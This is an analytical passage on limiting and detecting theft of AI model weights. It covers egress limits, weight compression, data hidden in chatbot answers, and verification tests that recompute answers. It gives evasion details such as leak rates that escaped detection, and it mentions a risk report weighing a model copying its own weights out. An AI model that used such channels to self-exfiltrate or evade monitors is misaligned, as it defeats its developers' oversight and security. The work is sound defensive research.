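SC-31 and the Common Criteria both leave the maximum rate of a covert channel blank. A company protecting a large AI model could base this limit on the size of the model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte (TB), or 8 × 10^12 bits. That is about 380 times the size of the satellite image collection in Gligor's guide.

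### Size divided by rate

An attacker who can send data out at a steady rate *R* needs time *T* to steal a secret of size *S*:

*T* = *S* / *R*

To make the theft last at least *T*, the owner has to keep the total rate below *S* / *T*. Ten years is about 316 million seconds, so the limit for 1 TB of weights is about 25,000 bits per second, or 274 megabytes a day.

| Rate (bits per second) | Time to send 1 TB of weights | Time to send a 256-bit key |
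|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 million years | 43 minutes |
| 1 | 250,000 years | 4 minutes |
| 100 | 2,500 years | 2.6 seconds |
| 25,000 | 10 years | 0.01 seconds |
| 9.3 million (100 gigabytes a day) | 10 days | 0.00003 seconds |

The Orange Book's figures suit neither the weights nor the key. Even at 100 bits per second, which the book called high, stealing the weights would take 2,500 years, so a company would gain almost nothing by slowing its systems to reach 1 bit per second. But at 0.1 bits per second, the rate above which the guideline advised auditing, an attacker could steal the key in 43 minutes.

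An attacker who has stolen an encrypted copy of the model needs only the decryption key to read it. The calculation should therefore use the size of the smallest secret that would give the attacker the model. A limit based on 1 TB is safe only if the company protects its keys in some other way.

The ten-year period is also a choice. A company might accept a shorter one if it expects the model to be obsolete sooner, or if it is confident it would detect a theft within days.

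### Greenblatt's upload limit

Ryan Greenblatt applied this reasoning to AI in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Greenblatt worked out many of the details, but expected that security specialists already knew the general idea. Most data that people want to protect, such as source code or a dissident's emails, takes up little space. Model weights are so large that a company might be able to prevent their theft by limiting the total data that leaves the servers running the model, even if an attacker had completely taken over those servers.

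*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a single wire that can carry only 100 gigabytes a day. An attacker can't take more than that in a day, even with full control of the computer at the other end.

The limit can't be lower than the output customers need, so the protection depends on how much text a model generates relative to the size of its weights. Greenblatt estimated this ratio from the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to get the best model from a given amount of computing. They imply training on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. A company's best model would probably process at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training, because a company with more demand than that would do better to spend more on training. Many of those tokens would be input, which doesn't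 have to leave the data centre.

Greenblatt concluded that a top model's lifetime output would probably exceed the size of its weights by no more than a few orders of magnitude, and might be about the same size. The protection a limit gives varies greatly across that range. If the lifetime output is smaller than the weights, a limit can prevent the theft altogether, but if it is a thousand times larger, an attacker who took over the whole link could steal a model with a two-year working life in less than a day.

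Greenblatt imagined GPT-6, then a future model, writing a short book for every person on Earth, about 8 × 10^14 tokens in total. If compressed to a tenth of a bit per token, the books would take up 10 TB, compared with an estimated 100 TB for the model's weights.

Later estimates are less favourable. Rinberg and colleagues put both OpenAI's daily text output and the size of a leading model at about 1 TB, so a limit just high enough for that output would delay a theft by about a day. The output figure is a rough guess, extrapolated from traffic at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. A reader who commented on the post estimated 1 to 10 TB both for the weights and for each data centre's daily output, which gives a similar ratio. By these figures, a company couldn't run a popular chatbot under the ten-year limit of 274 megabytes a day, which is less than a three-thousandth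 of OpenAI's estimated output.

Greenblatt suggested several ways to reduce the output besides compressing it. Researchers who use the model heavily could work on computers beside the data centre, and those computers would have their own upload limit. If the model drafts several answers and picks the best, the rejected drafts can stay inside the data centre. Most of the model's intermediate reasoning can stay there too.

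Another suggestion is for the company to reorder the model's neurons regularly, which would make a slow theft harder to complete. A consistent reordering changes where each weight is stored but not what the model does, so the pieces an attacker copies at different times won't fit together unless the attacker finds a way to match them up.

Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, estimated about a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to get past the data centre's physical security, and about a 60 per cent chance that limiting and compressing output would at least be a useful line of defence.

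### Anthropic's egress limits

An egress limit is an enforced cap on the total data that may leave a protected set of machines in a given time. In a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, which it applies to its more capable models, Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress limits around the systems that hold its model weights. The limits were among more than 100 new security controls. Many of the others followed established practice, but the company called the egress limits more experimental.

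Anthropic relies on the limits to give it time to detect a theft. It expects them to become low enough that an attacker who has already compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. The attacker would have to transfer the weights slowly or use an unusual amount of bandwidth, which security systems could detect and block.

Introducing the limits also helped the company detect and respond to attacks, because it first had to find out what data was leaving its internal systems. The company said that it might eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks, and that egress limits were a step in that direction.

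In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that the limits made stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. It also considered the possibility that Claude Opus 4.6 would try to copy its own weights to an outside server. The model would face the same limits, and employees might notice a job using too much bandwidth. But for this risk, Anthropic rated its security measures for the weights as only a weak mitigating factor, and its monitoring of how employees use the model as a moderate one.

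Neither report gives a rate when describing the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. The company also says its ASL-3 security isn't designed to stop state attackers who specifically target it.

### Weight Enclaves in the SL5 draft

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on state attackers. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, published this first draft in March 2026. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND Corporation report. The draft assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

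Under the draft, every system that needs direct access to the weights of the most sensitive models belongs in a *Weight Enclave*, an isolated group of machines in a single facility. The company trains, runs and studies these models there, using only software that it has tested and signed. The enclave is part of a larger network that has no outside connection.

Hardware must limit how fast data can leave each enclave. The company bases this limit on the size of the model and the attackers it expects, so that copying the weights out would take too long to be practical. Thiergart and colleagues intend the limit to hold even if the company never detects the attempt and its other defences fail.

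The rule assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. The draft states this assumption and requires other controls where it doesn't hold. The assumption looks doubtful for a public chatbot, since the weights and the output are both estimated at 1 TB. It is more plausible for the draft's main use case, a company close to fully automating its AI research, which would get more of a model's value from internal work than from customers.

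Even then, the company may need to reduce the output. The draft suggests combining results inside the enclave and removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. The protected model could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, for less capable models outside to carry out.

A limit that delays a thief for ten years would delay the company's own copy just as long. The draft therefore requires companies to use encrypted physical media, such as drives, for any transfer too large for the limit. This could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training. As a speculative alternative, the draft suggests exchanging updates once a day on physical media.

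The draft lists the specific bandwidth thresholds among its open questions, so for now each company has to calculate its own limit.

### SC-31 and NIST's data-centre draft

The SL5 draft adds requirements to NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue but doesn't select SC-31, the catalogue's control for covert channel analysis. It puts the egress limit under SC-7(10), which covers preventing the removal of data and requires tests of whether data can get out. A later version could add SC-31, since this one covers only measures that take years to prepare.

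The draft comes closest to covert channel analysis in a rule about AI chips. Under this rule, a company must ensure that an attacker who controls the host computer can't combine individually harmless operations to send out confidential data. This resembles the problem of combining covert channels, but the draft doesn't require the company to list the possible channels or estimate their rates.

NIST's July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), is less specific about egress limits. It mentions that some high-security centres can limit the rate of data through the gateways where it enters and leaves, but it suggests no rate and no method for choosing one. It warns about side channels between customers who share hardware but doesn't discuss covert channels.

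Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centres lack established security standards, and they intend their analysis as a foundation for future guidelines. The law firm Wiley Rein noted in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the draft is voluntary for private companies but could later become part of federal procurement requirements. The public comment period ended on 25 September 2026.

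### Channels through the link and around it

Shannon's method of counting messages explains why an egress limit works without a list of covert channels. A link that carries at most *R* bits per second can deliver at most 2^(*Rt*) different sequences in *t* seconds. Someone outside therefore can't learn more than *Rt* bits from those sequences, however the data reached the link.

Inside the enclave, one program might pass the weights to another through a cache, a file lock or an undiscovered channel, and the second program might then hide them in the model's answers. Han and Talbot measured a channel on an H100 GPU at 44 megabits per second, which could move 1 TB between two programs in about two days. But if the only way out of the enclave carries 25,000 bits per second, sending the weights out still takes ten years. The limit also holds when several channels leak more together than they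 do separately, as in Browne's example.

But the limit has to account for the timing of messages as well as their contents. Suppose a gateway enforces a daily quota by counting bytes, but lets each message leave at any moment. A one-byte message contains 8 bits. If an observer can distinguish a million possible sending times, the choice of time can carry almost 20 more bits. Greenblatt thought that a company could keep such signals negligible, but that it might have to protect the computers operating the cable from compromise. The gateway could also send fixed-size packets at fixed intervals, using dummy packets when it has no data.

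An egress limit does not stop data that leaves by another route, such as radio signals from the equipment, changes in its power use or a drive in someone's pocket. Greenblatt therefore proposed a building with one entrance, thick walls, shielding against radio signals and searches of everyone who leaves. The SL5 draft separately requires radio shielding and power conditioning under TEMPEST, the US government's standards for stray signals from electronic equipment, and bans wireless devices. But it permits encrypted physical media, which bypass the limit, and a single drive can hold an entire 1 TB model.

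A company with several enclaves also has to add up their limits. If ten enclaves hold the same weights and each can release 25,000 bits per second, an attacker who controls all ten could copy a different tenth of the model from each and finish in one year.

### Differences from the Orange Book

| | Orange Book guideline | Egress limit for weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the number applies to | Each covert channel separately | All data through the link, including legitimate output |
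| How the owner knows the rate | The developer measures or estimates it | Hardware or network controls enforce it |
| Basis for the number | Terminal speed and the cost of slowing the system | Size of the weights and the time a theft should take |
| Channels nobody has found | Not covered | Covered if they use the link |
| What happens above the number | The developer closes, slows, audits or documents the channel where possible | The link doesn't carry the excess; large transfers go by physical media |

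Unlike an estimated rate, an enforced limit doesn't become outdated when the hardware changes. An egress limit also avoids the slowdown that delays and fuzzy time caused inside the computer, because it restricts only what the machines in the enclave send out.

The Orange Book couldn't have used an egress limit to solve the covert channel problem. On a multilevel system, High and Low ran on the same computer, with no single link between them to limit. Low's owner was also a legitimate user, entitled to read Low's output. The closest equivalent was the Multics bandwidth limiter, but it covered only the events its developers had identified, in one process at a time. An egress limit is possible for weights because the company can put everything that needs them on one side of a boundary and treat everyone on the other side as a potential thief.

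The SL5 draft provides for weaker independent checking than the Orange Book, which relied on government evaluators. The draft lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance.

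## What weakens a limit based on size

Under a limit of 25,000 bits per second, stealing a model takes ten years only if the thief has to send all 1 TB of its weights. Thieves often compress ordinary data before sending it, and they could do the same with a model.

### Compressing the weights

Companies compress their models to run them more cheaply, commonly to a half or a quarter of the original size. They rarely go much further because the compressed model still has to answer customers quickly and well. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with extra training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that this allows 16- to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs". Brown and Mazeika had reported the 16-fold figure in an earlier workshop paper,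 *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*

Brown and colleagues tested two small models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25 per cent. The compressed models' scores were measured after repair.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
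| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost little when compressed 14-fold, which the paper rounds up to 16. The larger one lost 22 points when compressed 11-fold, which is more than a minimal trade-off, although it had only a twentieth as much repair training. The evidence for much greater compression is weaker. Llama-3-70B's weights stayed numerically close to the originals at 160-fold, but Brown and colleagues did not test whether the compressed model still worked.

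To estimate theft time, they assumed a 32-fold reduction in the model's size, which they called extreme. At 25,000 bits per second, a thief could then send the 1 TB model in about four months instead of ten years. To restore the ten-year figure, the company would have to lower its limit to about 800 bits per second. That may be slightly too pessimistic, because the factor of 32 starts from 16 bits per parameter and the 1 TB model already uses only 8. Compressing the model to the same final size would therefore shrink it 16-fold, and the limit would be about 1,600 bits per second.

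Brown and colleagues also considered a thief who hides the weights in answers to customer accounts under the thief's control. The number of days this takes is

*T* = compressed size / (output per account per day × number of accounts × fraction that can carry hidden data)

They assumed a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, 200,000 accounts (0.2 per cent of the service's daily users) and a hidden fraction of one tenth. Their formula gives these times:

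| What each account receives in a day | Full weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Also 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Adding one image a day to the output reduces the time needed to steal the weights more than compressing the weights does. Brown and colleagues therefore suggested separating the language model from the machines that produce the final images and sound, so that the link from the language model has to carry only its own output.

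If the company has a 0.1 per cent chance of detecting the thief each day, compression raises the chance of an undetected theft through text from about 0.2 per cent to 83 per cent. The 0.1 per cent figure is a guess, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that a faster thief is easier to detect.

The paper's defences against compression added little time. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. Brown and colleagues also tested regular changes to how the weights are stored, similar to the reordering that Greenblatt had suggested. An attacker could easily make a single layer usable again, though recovering the whole model at once was much harder. They preferred a watermark in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. It survived further training, but they did not test it against deliberate removal, and it can only help to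 trace a model after the theft.

### When the permitted output is as large as the weights

A limit also has to allow enough traffic to serve customers. By the estimate in the previous section, a large provider sends out about 1 TB of text a day, as much data as a leading model contains, so a limit that allows this traffic also allows a thief to send out a model in a day. If the company splits the traffic equally across ten sites, each link needs a tenth of the capacity, and a thief who controls one site needs ten days. A thief who controls all ten sites still needs only one day.

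The company could also compress the text before it crosses the link, which would let it lower the limit. The sender and receiver both run the same small language model, which predicts each token from those before it. Tokens with a higher predicted probability take fewer bits to send, so better predictions make the message smaller.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how far text from real chatbot conversations could be compressed. A general-purpose model compressed it to 18 per cent of its original size. Versions adapted to particular topics reduced it to 9 per cent, or 10 per cent when software chose the version from the customer's prompt alone. At 10 per cent, the provider could lower its limit enough that stealing a 1 TB model would take ten days.

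If the customer doesn't need the exact wording, the model can also rewrite its answer as briefly as possible. On mathematics competition problems, this reduced the answers to 3 to 4 per cent of their original size, which would extend the time needed for the theft to about four weeks. But customers would receive the rewritten answer instead of the original, perhaps without knowing it, and any errors in the rewriting could affect their work.

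The most extreme method keeps the large model behind the link and lets a small one outside answer the customer. The small model drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the large model sends back ten bits. The large model can work out the questions by running its own copy of the small one. On easier tests, this corrected 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that the small model had got wrong and a larger one could solve, compared with 7 to 38 per cent on harder tests. Much of the gain on the easier tests came from the small model rechecking its work, since it did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. Ten bits also can't supply a fact that the small model's questions don't cover.

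*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that a reliable version of this method could extend the theft to 250 days, but says the method isn't ready for use. Even the exact methods are fragile, because both ends must calculate identical probabilities. A small numerical difference can make the rest of a message unreadable.

Compressing text only partly offsets compressing weights. If the text shrinks tenfold and the weights shrink 32-fold, a thief using the whole link could send the model in seven and a half hours.

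A reader of the post raised a strong objection to the one-day figure, which was that customers would notice if every request failed for a day. A thief who takes the whole link blocks legitimate answers, and taking only a tenth of it would require ten times as long. However, the limit has to exceed average traffic to allow for busy periods, and a thief could use this spare capacity without interrupting the service. The post's reply was that a limiter can allow short bursts while capping the daily total.

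A patient thief would therefore try to keep customers supplied with normal-looking answers and hide the weights inside them.

### Recomputing answers to find hidden data

Many different answers to a question can look normal, so reading an answer is a poor way to find hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes recomputing the answers instead. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt, settings and seed can repeat the choice.

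Their system works in three steps:

1. A gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server recomputes a random sample of the answers.
3. The security team investigates answers that differ too much from the recomputed ones.

Auditors of older systems often couldn't tell a message from noise, but here the company can calculate what an honest machine should have produced.

The match isn't perfect, because computers round numbers and a GPU may add them in a different order when it is busy. If two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times. At about 95 per cent of the points in the answers, only one next token ever appeared. The figure was 99.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B on a machine they controlled.

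The verifier has to accept any token that rounding could plausibly explain. *DiFR* (2025), a companion paper, treats this as a statistical test of whether numerical noise alone accounts for the differences. If the verifier would accept *n* different tokens at some point in an answer, the choice between them can carry at most log₂ *n* bits, which is zero when it would accept only one. The sum of these limits across the answer bounds the hidden data, however the sender encodes it.

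Rinberg and colleagues tested four models on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the verifier cut a sender's capacity to less than 0.5 per cent of what it would be unchecked, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days. The paper gives inconsistent false-alarm rates, below 1 in 100 tokens in the abstract and 1 in 10,000 in the list of contributions. A 500-token answer would contain up to about five wrongly flagged tokens at the first rate, while only about one answer in twenty would contain any at the second.

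The 200-fold slowdown was also measured on ordinary prompts. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found that an attacker who also chooses the prompts could cut the slowdown to between 60-fold and 118-fold, depending on the model.

Checking an answer takes much less computation than generating it. The model normally produces one token at a time, but the verifier already has the whole answer and can process it in a single pass, typically with 3 to 10 times the throughput. The verifier also needs to check only a sample of messages. If 1 per cent of messages contain hidden data, 460 random checks have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one such message, and 12,460 checks have the same chance of including at least 100. For a provider that sends 1 TB a day in 2-kilobyte messages, 12,460 checks would cover about one in 40,000 of a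 day's messages.

These guarantees hold only if the attacker cannot control the verifier, alter the logs, choose the seeds or predict which answers the company will check. The method also only detects theft, so it is of little use if the weights are gone before someone investigates. An egress limit helps by giving the security team time to respond. Alternatively, the company could hold back each answer until it passes the check, but it would have to check every answer and make customers wait.

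Recomputing an answer can't reveal data hidden in its timing, in the headers of network packets or in small variations in the physical signal. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed to erase these channels. Neither recomputation nor the gateway can stop someone from bypassing the link, for example by copying the weights through a developer's computer.

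### A test that can run indefinitely

A patient sender may leave too little evidence in any one answer to justify an alarm, so the company has to combine evidence from many answers. But each test is another chance for a false alarm. A test with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each day has a 63 per cent chance of raising at least one over 100 days.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a test that limits the risk of a false alarm however long it runs. Counting answers with a mismatched token doesn't work well, because 41 to 87 per cent of honest answers contained one, depending on the model. The test therefore also considers how close the competing tokens were, since rounding can easily explain a mismatch between near-ties but not one between tokens that were far apart.

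The company first uses answers from a trusted period to estimate how often honest answers contain a mismatch beyond a given distance. Let *q* be a cautious upper estimate of this frequency. The evidence starts at 1, and after each new answer the test multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The test sets λ, which controls the size of the change, using only earlier answers. For example, if *q* is 0.1 and λ is 5, a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and its absence halves it. If mismatches occur one time in ten, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so honest traffic gives the evidence no tendency to grow on average.

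The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 200. A gambler who starts with one coin and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever holding 200 coins, and the same mathematics limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 0.5 per cent. Allowing another 0.5 per cent for a mistake in estimating *q* raises that limit to 1 per cent. The actual test averages the evidence for seven distances, so the company doesn't have to guess in advance which will be most revealing.

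Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each of four models. When the sender didn't know the seed, the test detected every stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A single-token alarm that used the 2025 paper's rules missed all these streams and went off on every honest one.

A sender who knows the seed can stay closer to the pattern of honest rounding. The researchers tested this sender at three rates for each model:

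| Model | Hidden bits per token | Streams detected within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 / 0.018 / 0.036 | 0% / 46% / 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 / 0.026 / 0.047 | 6% / 100% / 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010 / 0.024 / 0.046 | 0% / 0% / 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007 / 0.017 / 0.030 | 0% / 0% / 0% |

The last two models produced more large mismatches when running honestly, which made the sender harder to detect. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Rounding may change which parameters they use, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues cautioned that four models were too few to show that this was the cause. The false-alarm guarantee also holds only while the model, equipment and mix of prompts stay the same as in the trusted period. If any of these changes, the company may have to recalibrate the test.

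A few hundredths of a bit per token can still leak a lot of data. At 2 bytes per token, 1 TB of text per day is 500 billion tokens. If a thief controlled all of that text and hid 0.03 bits in each token, sending a 1 TB model would take about a year and a half, or about 17 days if the model were first made 32 times smaller. The experiment doesn't show whether the thief would remain undetected for that long, since each stream contained only 250 answers. But at the same rate, a 256-bit key would take only about 30 answers of the average length that Qwen3-30B-A3B gave in the test.

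### Keys, adapters and algorithms

An AI company has many secrets much smaller than a complete model. One is an *adapter*, a compact set of changes that specializes an existing model for a particular task. If the underlying model is public, an attacker needs only the adapter to obtain the company's version. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* puts a typical adapter at 10 to 200 megabytes.

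The post also estimates the traffic of a small team that runs such a model on its own premises. About 20 AI safety researchers received roughly 5 gigabytes a week from their models. Under a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, a 100-megabyte adapter could be sent out in 2.4 hours. Compressing the team's text tenfold and lowering the limit to match would lengthen the transfer only to a day.

Short descriptions of training methods are smaller still. Ten pages of text contain about 240,000 bits before compression, and could explain an idea that took a company months to develop. The following table applies the size calculation to these secrets:

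| Secret | Time at 25,000 bits per second | Time at 800 bits per second | Limit needed for a ten-year theft (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB of weights | 10 years | 320 years | 25,000 |
| The same weights, compressed 32-fold | 4 months | 10 years | 800 |
| 100-megabyte adapter | 9 hours | 12 days | 2.5 |
| Ten pages of text | 10 seconds | 5 minutes | 0.0008 |
| 256-bit key | 0.01 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.0000008 |

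Protecting the adapter for ten years requires a limit close to the Orange Book's 1 bit per second, and protecting the text or the key requires one far below that. No company could serve customers through a link that slow. Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion suits these secrets better because it is based on whether a particular message can leak within a given time.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues concluded that inference verification would not protect small secrets, although the leak rates their test missed might be low enough to hinder the theft of a whole model. A company can still keep some of these secrets away from the machines an attacker is likely to control. Rinberg and colleagues recommended encrypting stored copies of a model with keys protected by hardware. Training methods are harder to isolate because the researchers who use them have to know them.
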